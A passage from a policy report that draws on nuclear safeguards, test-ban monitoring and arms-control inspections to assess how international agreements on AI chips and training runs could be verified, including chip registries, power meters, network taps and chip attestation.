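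Published analyses reach much the same result. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated a threshold of 246 kg for Japan's Rokkasho plant (cited in Lyman, 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*). He used the same formula, so his slightly lower figure implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg. An older safeguards study available from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, found that design changes could bring a plant handling 1,500 kg a year within the detection goals, but that plants handling 8,000 to 10,000 kg would need additional capability.

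Lyman and the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project both oppose weak safeguards on plutonium plants and have a policy to promote. The Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) says the agency still cannot confidently detect the removal of many bombs' worth of material in time. But the 1 per cent figure is the IAEA's own. It dates from the 1970s, and the agency's 2022 glossary still lists it.

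More frequent stocktaking would reveal smaller losses, because less material passes through between counts. With the same 1 per cent error, a monthly balance would detect a loss of about 22 kg and a weekly one about 5 kg. These figures are optimistic, since they leave out the error in measuring material still inside the machinery. Lyman adds that a full inventory takes about a week, so an operator could not do one every week and still run the plant. Operators can instead estimate the material in process without stopping the plant, a practice called near-real-time accounting. Inspectors also supplement the balance with seals and cameras.

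In practice, discrepancies have taken years to resolve. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, powder collected inside the equipment, and the unexplained difference in the plant's accounts reached about 69 kg in 1994. The operator resisted opening the equipment to measure the residue, and agreed only after an American campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and by November 1996 it had reduced the difference to less than 10 kg.

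At the THORP reprocessing plant in England, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, more than 23 significant quantities. The plant's safeguards department was the first to notice a problem, from an anomaly in the accounts, eight months after the leak began. In neither case had anyone stolen plutonium, but if someone had taken a few kilograms during those months, the theft would have been very hard to distinguish from the error.

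### What Iraq left out and what South Africa had already made

Even a perfect balance covers only the material that a state has declared. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and during the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked the research-reactor fuel it had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found no significant loss, and Iraq's accounts of this fuel were broadly correct. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Iraq had built electromagnetic separators at Tarmiya, a site it had never declared, and had done some of the research at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors did not routinely visit.

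In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. But Lyman notes that the agency's head of safeguards conceded that these powers could not guarantee the discovery of every undeclared activity.

South Africa had made weapons material before inspectors arrived. It joined the treaty in July 1991 and declared a stock of highly enriched uranium, but the IAEA had no earlier count to compare it with. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining. The agency now had to judge whether the declared stock included everything South Africa's pilot enrichment plant had produced since the 1970s.

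Inspectors reconstructed the plant's history from its operating records and interviews with staff. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, so inspectors could use the amount fed into the plant to calculate how much uranium-235 went in. That should equal the total in the enriched product, the depleted waste and known losses. The first calculations did not balance, but after studying the records more closely, the agency concluded that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have made.

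This kind of reconstruction is weaker than monitoring the material from the start, because a small hidden stock could fall within its margin of error. It also depended on South Africa's government having kept its records and wanting inspectors to believe it. If the government had destroyed the operating logs along with the bombs, inspectors would have had far less evidence.

### From uranium accounts to chip registries

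Chips are easier to count than plutonium in solution because each chip is a separate item and its maker can give it a serial number. In this respect, a data centre is more like a store of fuel assemblies than a reprocessing plant. Apart from clerical errors, there should be no difference between the recorded and counted inventories.

An inspector also would not have to examine every chip. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If the inspector picks 230 at random from the declared list and asks to see each one, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one will be missing. The IAEA's 2001 glossary calls this detection probability "high". If only 100 chips are gone, the inspector needs a sample of about 2,300, which is still only 2.3 per cent of the total.

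The calculation assumes the inspector can tell a genuine chip from a substitute. An operator could fill the empty slots with older chips, just as a state might replace fuel with dummies. It could also borrow chips from another site for the day. Serial numbers make borrowing harder because those on borrowed chips would not match the site's records, but an operator can copy a printed label. A reliable registry therefore needs each chip to have a built-in identifier that is hard to forge.

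Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. One reason is that developers may learn to train one model across many small sites, while the chip supply chain is narrow. Their approach is to count the chips first, using either declarations and inspections or monitoring at the factories, and then keep them under observation.

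The AI chip supply chain is most concentrated before the chips are finished. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the industry depends on TSMC for almost all advanced processors and on three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, for the fast memory that AI chips need. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because it would have to be too large and complex. An inspectorate could record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation. Chips therefore look better suited to accounting than uranium, which many countries can mine.

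But access to TSMC would not let inspectors account for Huawei's chips made in China. They would need the Chinese government's agreement to do that, or estimates like those Epoch AI makes from reported sales.

The IAEA requires an itemised list of the nuclear material at each facility. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes an AI equivalent, in which data centres would confidentially send a central authority a list of their chips, memory, servers, networking hardware and cooling systems. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no such authority exists. Large companies presumably already keep inventories of equipment this expensive, so the obstacle is the lack of an institution to report to.

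A registry would also have to follow chips after their first sale. Under IAEA rules, a state that sends nuclear material abroad reports the shipment, and the agency matches it with the receiving state's report. Similarly, a chip's seller could report its serial number to the registry, and the buyer could confirm that it arrived. The registry would also need a rule for scrapped chips. The IAEA ends safeguards on waste only when the nuclear material is so diluted or consumed that nobody could practicably recover it for nuclear use. By the same standard, a discarded chip would stay registered until someone had destroyed it.

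### Chips without a known owner

Anyone starting a chip registry now would face South Africa's problem on a much larger scale, because manufacturers have already sold millions of chips. The best public substitute for an opening inventory is Epoch AI's ownership data, which Koopmanschap and Barten use to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, the data attribute 1.12 million to China, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

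In principle, 4.5 million chips would fill 45 clusters of 100,000 chips each, or 33 without the Chinese share. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million untraced, enough for ten such clusters.

These are upper bounds on what someone could hide among the untraced chips, not estimates of hidden clusters. Many of the chips probably belong to ordinary businesses that own a few hundred or a few thousand each. Some may not be running yet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* generally counts chips from when the manufacturer records the sale, which may be when they reach a company that assembles servers. Delivery and installation can take weeks or months more. Anyone who gathered 100,000 untraced chips in one place would also risk detection by satellite.

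The bound can also be too low, because knowing who owns a chip does not guarantee knowing where it is. Epoch AI estimates ownership from company disclosures, analysts' research and press reports, and does not check serial numbers. Its Chinese total excludes smuggled chips, so some of them may still be counted among the 15.7 million as the property of their first buyer.

The unit is also in some doubt. Koopmanschap and Barten refer to "chips", but Epoch AI normally reports these totals in H100-equivalents. One of Google's newest processors counts as about 2.3 H100s, so 100,000 H100-equivalents could be as few as 43,000 physical chips. A registry would have to record both the number and type of chips.

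Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Inspectors could therefore get most of an opening inventory from these five American companies. The rest would be harder to account for, and a state or company with something to hide would prefer to be among those other owners.

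### Smuggled chips and rented ones

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the rules. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That would be enough for one very large cluster, though smugglers deal in smaller lots and the chips probably went to many buyers. Without a registry of chips, it is hard to narrow the range.

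Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. Huang maintained that the company had complied with export controls. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

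Both of Huang's statements could be true. A sale may be lawful when Nvidia makes it, and a later owner may then move the servers somewhere the law forbids. American lawmakers are particularly concerned about intermediaries in Southeast Asia. A manufacturer's sales records end with its customer, and if that customer assembles servers, they end before the chips reach a data centre. The testimony is good evidence that diversion happens, because it comes from someone with strong commercial reasons to play it down, but it does not help estimate the amount.

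A registry with regular counts would make this kind of diversion riskier. A company in Malaysia that had bought 10,000 chips, for example, would have to show them to inspectors at the next count or name the new owner. It could still invent a buyer, so inspectors would have to visit the buyer too. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommended that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, "maintain visibility into sales of US chips". This would improve the US government's records without an international agreement, but only for American chips.

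Renting is harder to deal with because no chips go missing. A Chinese developer can use chips in another country over the internet while every chip stays in its declared rack, so the owner's inventory still balances. Mollman reports that remote access also concerns the lawmakers.

Renting chips is normal practice in the industry as well as a loophole, and Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced separate estimates in September for five leading developers, because ownership data did not show who uses the chips. To track rented computing, a monitor needs the cloud company's customer records and has to establish who is behind each customer. A buyer who uses a shell company to get chips could also use one to rent them.

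### Where chips differ from plutonium

Reactor fuel changes composition as it is used, but a chip can look exactly the same after a forbidden training run. If inspectors count 100,000 chips in January and the same 100,000 in April, they know that none are missing, but not what the chips were used for in between.

Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest accounting for chip-hours as well as chips. The data centre would keep a registry of its computing jobs and let a verifier check it, for instance by rerunning some jobs. The data centre would have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a prohibited training run. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult, partly because the reruns would need a computer that both sides trusted.

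As at the plutonium plant, a small unverified percentage of a very large total can be enough for a violation. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 90 days provides 216 million chip-hours. If the verifier can confirm 95 per cent of them, 10.8 million remain unconfirmed, equivalent to 5,000 chips running for the whole period. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, those chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Four of the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would prohibit training runs above a fixed size, and a run of this size would exceed the limit in two of them.

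Timely detection also works differently for chips than for nuclear material. Someone who steals chips has to transport and install them before training anything, which could take months, so a count every three months might catch the theft in time. An operator who misuses chips already running in a declared data centre can start a forbidden training run immediately.

Plutonium remains useful to a bomb-maker for thousands of years, but AI chips lose their value quickly. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022. By January 2026, it was bringing in less than 10 per cent of the company's AI revenue, and the newer B300 was bringing in most of it (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). This makes starting a chip registry late less of a problem, because the chips missing from its opening inventory will make up a shrinking share of the world's computing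 power. But those chips will still work, and better training methods may let a developer do more with them. Owners replacing old chips may also sell them to smaller buyers, who are harder to track.

The IAEA has been able to keep its significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change. There is no agreed equivalent for chips. Of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, one would start monitoring at 16 H100s, while two others set levels of computing speed equivalent to roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. Whatever figure governments chose, they would have to restate it for each new generation of chips and lower it as developers learned to train the same model with less computation.

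## Recording activity with fixed instruments: nuclear tests and training runs

Counting chips every few months cannot show what they computed between counts. Instruments that record continuously might, and nuclear monitors have used them for decades. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size. Because an explosion is brief and inspectors are unlikely to be nearby, the treaty relies on a worldwide network of such instruments.

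### How the test-ban network works

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), in Vienna, runs the network. CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* gives its planned size as 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, of which about 90 per cent are already working. There are four kinds of station:

- 170 seismic stations measure shock waves in the ground.
- 11 hydroacoustic stations pick up sound waves in the ocean.
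- 60 infrasound stations detect sound waves in the air that are too low for people to hear.
- 80 radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and some also look for radioactive gases. The laboratories help to identify what they collect.

Local institutions operate the stations under contract, so the CTBTO has to guard against a host altering the data. Each station digitally signs its data stream, and the equipment enclosures have devices that detect tampering.

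North Korea's third nuclear test shows how the network detects and locates an explosion. At 02:57:51 universal time on 12 February 2013, an explosion shook the ground at the country's test site. Ninety-four of the network's seismic stations and two infrasound stations recorded it. The shock waves reached nearby stations before distant ones, so computers in Vienna could calculate the location from the differences in arrival time. Member states received the first data in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test, according to CTBTO (2013).

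Analysts then went through the recordings and sent out a reviewed bulletin by about 17:00 the next day, well inside the treaty's deadline. CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013) puts the magnitude at 4.9 and the location within an area of 181 square kilometres.

The analysts also had to rule out an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, which mainly produces compression waves. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other and produce much stronger sideways and surface waves. Analysts can usually tell the two apart by comparing the strength of these waves. Depth also helps, because many earthquakes start far deeper than anyone can dig.

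But a large chemical explosion produces much the same waves as a nuclear one. Only radioactivity can show that a blast was nuclear, and an underground test may release very little of it. A month after the 2013 test, the network had still found none. At 55 days, a station at Takasaki, in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres from the test site, detected two radioactive forms of the gas xenon. They decay at different rates, so the ratio between them indicates when the nuclear reaction took place, in this case more than 50 days earlier. Weather models showed that the gas could have come from the North Korean site. A reactor could have released the same gases, and CTBTO experts were still ruling out other sources when they announced the detection.

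CTBTO figures for four of North Korea's six declared tests show that the network became much better at locating explosions as it grew, but not at proving they were nuclear.

| Test | Stations that detected it | Estimated location area | Radioactive xenon |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 22 | 880 km² | After two weeks, in Canada |
| May 2009 | 61 | 265 km² | None |
| February 2013 | 96 | 181 km² | After 55 days, in Japan and Russia |
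| September 2017 | 134 | 109 km² | None |

North Korea's 2006 test was small and the monitoring network was only 60 per cent operational, but the network still detected xenon from it 7,500 kilometres away, according to CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. The 2017 test was the largest of the six, yet no station detected any radioactive material from it. Few people doubted that it was nuclear, because North Korea said so and had tested at the same site before, but a state that denied testing would have been harder to contradict.

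The size of a bomb is also uncertain. The CTBTO first put the magnitude of North Korea's September 2017 test at 5.8 and later at 6.1 (*September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test*, 2017). Seismologists commonly assume that magnitude rises by about 0.75 for each tenfold increase in explosive yield, so the 0.3 increase multiplies the estimated yield by about 2.5. NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, calculated 120 kilotons from the lower magnitude (*Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017*, 2017). KGOU (2017) reported that the CTBTO later gave a range of 100 to 600 kilotons.

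The CTBTO supplies data and analysis, and the treaty leaves member states to judge whether a state has tested a bomb. If they remained in doubt, they could send inspectors to search up to 1,000 square kilometres for radioactivity and other traces. But inspections can start only once the treaty is in force, which requires 44 named states to ratify it. Nine have not, including the United States and China. Russia ratified the treaty and then withdrew its ratification, a step that the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls "backward".

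### Explosions too small to identify

The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, according to CTBTO (2026). On 22 June 2020 it detected two much smaller events, 12 seconds apart, in the area of Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary at the US State Department, said there was "very little possibility" that this was anything other than an explosion. China denied testing.

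Ben Dando, head of seismology at NORSAR, was less sure. He told NPR in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the ratio of the waves was consistent with an explosion, but that the signal was weak and came from a single station, in Kazakhstan. A natural event was still possible. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, likewise said in a statement (CTBTO, 2026) that nobody could assess the cause with confidence from these data alone.

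If it was a nuclear test, Dando estimated its apparent size at perhaps tens of tonnes of TNT. The real explosion could have been much larger if the bomb was set off in the middle of a big cavity, where the blast expands into empty space and pushes less violently on the rock. Dando said such a cavity might hide an explosion of hundreds of tonnes or even a kiloton. Yeaw accused China of using this technique, known as decoupling.

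On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives underground to improve detection of small nuclear tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the agency used a tunnel to imitate a decoupled explosion.

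Another approach would be to place instruments at the test sites. Jill Hruby, then head of the same US agency, suggested in 2023 that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to observe one another's underground experiments. These experiments use small amounts of nuclear material without starting a chain reaction. The detectors could confirm that none had occurred, but each country would have to let the others into its test site.

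### Building the network before the treaty

In 1957 scientists knew little about detecting underground tests. That September the United States set off a 1.7-kiloton bomb in Nevada, in the first underground test to contain all its radioactive products. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had not detected it beyond 400 kilometres. After scientists protested, the commission changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on a recording in Alaska that contained many other signals of about the same size. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), by an Italian seismologist who took part in much of the later work, calls this a low point in the technical discussion.

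Experts from East and West met in Geneva in 1958 to determine whether a test ban could be verified. They agreed that instruments could easily detect tests in the atmosphere and the ocean, but that underground tests were harder to detect. The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 control posts on land, which would identify 90 per cent of earthquakes equivalent in strength to a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the other 10 per cent. Soviet experts expected about 20 such cases a year, and American experts about 100.

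These unresolved cases led to the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. Daley notes that the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so a compromise on the number might not have been enough. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where doubtful cases required a visit.

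The United States had already started paying for better instruments. On 2 September 1959 the Department of Defense began Project Vela, funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA). Its seismology work aimed to detect smaller explosions, distinguish them reliably from earthquakes, and develop techniques for on-site inspection. Spending on that work reached $202 million before 1970, not adjusted for inflation, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). Vela also built satellite sensors to detect explosions in the atmosphere and space, according to DARPA's *Vela*.

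Part of the money bought identical seismographs for stations around the world, so that scientists could compare recordings from different countries. The first station opened in 1961, and by the early 1970s there were about 115 across most of the non-communist world, according to *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network*. *Seismograph diplomacy* recounts that American officials presented the network to host countries as a project in basic seismology and did not disclose its full surveillance purpose. The hosts gained a useful scientific instrument, which made the network easier for them to accept.

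IFP wants DARPA to run a programme like Vela for AI, and describes Vela as a project to verify the 1963 treaty. But Vela began almost four years before the treaty, so the government invested in detection without knowing what it would agree to. This strengthens the case for starting research on AI monitoring now.

Vela was an American programme, however, and other governments had little reason to trust its results. International work consisted of occasional meetings until 1976, when a disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War and from non-aligned countries such as India and Egypt. They designed a shared system in which stations would routinely send a few measurements of each signal, such as arrival time and strength, and provide the full recording only on request. In the late 1970s they sent these measurements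 by telex.

The group then tested its designs in three worldwide exercises, which began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. In the first two, up to four experimental data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results. The third produced a prototype of the centre now in Vienna. Console says that the exercises used mainly natural earthquakes. Governments could therefore test the whole system and find its faults without exposing military secrets or accusing anyone of cheating.

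The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 addressed a narrower dispute. A 1974 treaty had limited Soviet and American underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it was still stalled in the US Senate during the Reagan administration because of arguments over Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. Estimating a bomb's yield from its seismic magnitude was difficult because hard rock carries shock waves better than soft rock, so a bomb at the main Soviet site could look larger from abroad than an identical bomb in Nevada.

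Each country therefore let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions at the test site. The scientists buried a cable close to the bomb, and the advancing shock wave crushed it. They estimated the yield from how fast the cable shortened, and could compare the result with the seismic estimates. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

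### Why a training run needs instruments indoors

North Korea never signed the test-ban treaty and hosts none of its stations, but stations elsewhere detected all six of its declared tests because a country can't stop shock waves at its border. But a training run sends out no signal that reveals what the chips are computing, so a monitor needs instruments inside the data centre, installed with the host's consent.

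In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues accept that hacking and other intelligence operations can reveal important information about a rival's computing, but doubt that these methods could give reliable, continuing access to the details of every computation. The 1988 experiment is therefore a closer precedent for AI than the worldwide seismic network, because it had scientists work beside a secret device on the other side's territory to measure one agreed quantity.

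Data from training runs are also more sensitive than data from nuclear test monitoring. The CTBTO can share seismic data with tsunami warning centres and whale researchers, but Daley warns that even simple compliance reports from a data centre might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Designers therefore need instruments that show the monitor that the host is keeping a rule while concealing almost everything else.

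In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues examine instruments for overseeing thousands of AI chips over several months. They group the instruments into security features built into the chips, network taps, and analog sensors such as power meters. They would use these alongside evidence from staff and intelligence agencies.

### Power meters

A meter on the supply to a group of servers records how much power they draw over time. Software compares the pattern with those of known kinds of work. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, so their power use rises and falls in step. The power use of chips that answer customers' requests follows demand, which is less regular. The software could send the monitor only a conclusion, such as "training" or "serving customers", while the detailed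 readings stayed in the building.

Meters can also help to check how much computing a site has done. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the total from power readings and comparing it with the jobs the operator has declared. If the declared jobs account for too little of the total, the operator has to explain the rest. This would provide an independent check on the registry of chip-hours that Scher and Thiergart propose.

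An operator could defeat a simple meter by running pointless calculations to smooth out the pattern or imitate another kind of work. Honest operators can also produce confusing readings. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and then learns from the best of them, so much of the training looks like serving customers. Checking totals has a separate weakness, because it requires knowing how much computing the chips could do with a given amount of power. An operator with unusually efficient software could declare an ordinary job, finish it early and use the remaining time for something else.

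### Network taps and repeated computations

Chips in a training run constantly exchange data over cables, and a network tap copies this traffic. Handing the copy to a foreign government would give away the model, so the tap could instead produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the data. The string does not reveal the data, but if the operator later substituted different data, the string would no longer match.

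After the run, the operator declares what code, data and model it used. The verifier picks short segments of the run at random and has a trusted computer repeat them. If the declaration is true, the repeat should reproduce the traffic that the tap recorded. The verifier learns whether each segment matched, but does not see the model or the training data.

Random selection reduces the number of segments that need repeating, as it reduces the number of chips inspectors need to count. If the operator has lied about one segment in a hundred, and a false segment always fails the test, repeating 300 segments gives a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false segment, however long the run is.

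But two runs of the same calculation may not match exactly, even without cheating, because chips round numbers and small differences in the order of operations can change the last digits. The verifier therefore has to tolerate some mismatch, which a cheat may try to exploit. Detecting code and data designed to fool such tests is also an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues. The taps have to cover every relevant connection, including those between chips in the same server, and the strongest versions would require new hardware around the chips.

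Delay matters more in monitoring training runs than in monitoring a test ban. A seismic network detects an explosion only after it happens, but the tester still has to turn the result into a weapon. If a verifier takes months to repeat sampled parts of a training run, the developer may already have finished and copied the model. Daley argues that a system this slow would supply "information, not a warning", and wants checks to run during training.

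### Attestation by the chips

The chip can keep the most detailed record. Some AI chips already contain a secret cryptographic key and security features called confidential computing, which hide data even from the machine's owner. When the chip starts, it calculates a fingerprint of its software and signs it with the key. A verifier can check the signature against the manufacturer's records to confirm that a genuine chip is running approved software. That software could log what the chip computes. A signed record of what the hardware is or what it has run is called an attestation.

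This resembles the digital signature on data from a seismic station, but an advanced chip is much harder to check than a seismometer, which is a fairly simple device that all parties can take apart. Advanced chips are among the most complicated objects made, and Harack and colleagues say nobody can verify the full structure of a finished one without destroying it. China would have to trust that Nvidia had not built a hidden function into its chips, and the United States would have to trust the same of Huawei.

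The owner also has the chip and can attack it with laboratory equipment for as long as it likes. If it extracts the key, it can sign false records. Manufacturers designed these features largely to protect customers' data, and a government trying to hide a training run would be a far more determined opponent than most thieves. Attestation also does not work for chips the verifier does not know about, so it still requires a reliable inventory. Baker and colleagues think attestation could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of all these methods, but that owners might have to replace insecure chips. They consider taps and sensors better suited to existing hardware.

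### What exists and what somebody has to build

Harack and colleagues combine these instruments into a complete system. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can train models across many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty might cover even that work. They conclude that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules for AI in weapons.

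In their system, equipment in the operator's data centre produces commitments to the code, data and model used. The operator later sends the real data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both states helped build and secure. The other state sends its own secret tests there. The neutral centre checks the operator's data against the commitments, runs the tests and releases only the results.

Confidential computing on existing chips could produce the commitments, so part of the system could spread quickly. Where chips lack suitable features, or states do not trust them, special network equipment would do the same job. This equipment still has to be developed, but Harack and colleagues think that might take as little as several months of focused work, partly because it does not need the most advanced chips and rival states could manufacture it together. New features inside AI chips would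 take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power.

Both versions need very strong security and the neutral data centre, which does not exist. People must also inspect the hardware before it goes into use, and it must be monitored continuously afterwards. The estimate of several months therefore applies to one component under favourable conditions. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that many questions about the cost and difficulty of the network version remain open, and that none of this will happen without political will. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect states to be able to get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research advances substantially.

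Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two companies that are now testing parts of such a system. Amodo itself, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that uses network taps and repeated computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a computer has wiped its memory. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat them. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

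The Lucid project will probably produce the more useful evidence, since a verification system that works only with an honest operator is little use to a suspicious government. Both pilots are tiny compared with a frontier data centre, and a single rack cannot show whether taps would work on tens of thousands of chips without slowing them down. Both companies also have an interest in presenting the technology as feasible.

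IFP reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. It attributes part of the slow progress to the price of hardware, since a rack-scale system can cost more than $3 million and an ideal cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions. By comparison, ARPA budgeted $31 million for seismic research in 1970 alone, or well over $200 million in today's money. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that went into the 1996 treaty, and Daley argues that AI verification must be developed faster. He recommends short rounds of joint testing, which could begin with unofficial exercises before governments agree on any limits.

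## Inspecting sites on the ground

Power meters and network taps in a data centre are useful only if somebody has checked that they are on the right cables and that the operator has not tampered with them. That means letting foreign inspectors into the building. Governments have accepted inspections of some of their most secret weapons, though usually within narrow limits.

### Thirty inspectors at a factory gate

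In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side also wanted to know that the other was not building replacements. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that satellites could not confirm this. The missiles were smaller than those in silos, and their mobile launchers could move at night.

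Each country therefore stationed inspectors outside one of the other's factories. The treaty allowed up to 30 of them to keep watch round the clock, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The Americans lived beside a plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, and the Soviets beside one at Magna, Utah. They stayed until 31 May 2001.

The Soviet inspectors had the easier job, because the Utah plant had stopped making motors for the banned Pershing II missile in June 1987. According to a history of the inspections published by the Federation of American Scientists, they worked 24-hour shifts, checked every vehicle that left and walked around the perimeter at random times.

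Votkinsk was still making long-range missiles, which the treaty permitted. The Americans had to make sure that each missile leaving in a closed railcar was not a banned SS-20, without learning how the permitted missile worked. Their main tool was CargoScan, an X-ray machine for the railcars. It came into use in March 1990, more than a year and a half after the inspectors arrived. Until then, they measured what came out and used their right to have up to eight missile canisters opened each year.

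The scanner also caused the worst quarrel of the mission. In March 1990 the two sides disagreed about whether it was ready, and a missile left the plant during the dispute, according to The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*. Soviet officials worried about what the scans would show. The Americans changed some procedures and technical settings to address these concerns, and the scanner was working by the end of the month.

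A permanent post at the gate lets the host keep the factory's interior secret, since inspectors see only what comes out. For AI, this would suit chip factories, where a registry would begin. A post could also stop an operator from removing servers from a declared data centre. But a trained model can leave a data centre over a network cable, so a gate post would not show that a forbidden model had been built or copied.

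### Counting warheads at short notice

New START, which entered into force in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but one missile may carry several warheads hidden under its nose cone, so inspectors had to check the number on site.

Under New START, each side could make 18 visits a year, ten to sites with deployed weapons and eight to sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the US Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance in its *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). The earlier START I treaty had allowed 28 short-notice visits. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* argues that the reduction was less of a loss than it seems, because some of the new visits covered what had previously taken two, and Russia had fewer sites left to inspect.

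At a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the host opened it with the warheads covered, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their exact shape. If Russia had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten such visits in a year would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. If it had cheated on one missile in a hundred, the chance would have been only about 10 per cent, but a violation that small would have mattered much less.

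Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia barred American inspectors in August 2022, and in February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to respect the treaty's limits but stopped supplying data. The United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors from its bases.

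According to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet by the American non-profit NTI, the State Department never detected a Russian breakout from the treaty's limits. But the department said in three consecutive annual reports that, without inspections, it could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit. Some critics were already calling the treaty a "zombie", according to the Council on Foreign Relations in *Nukes Without Limits*.

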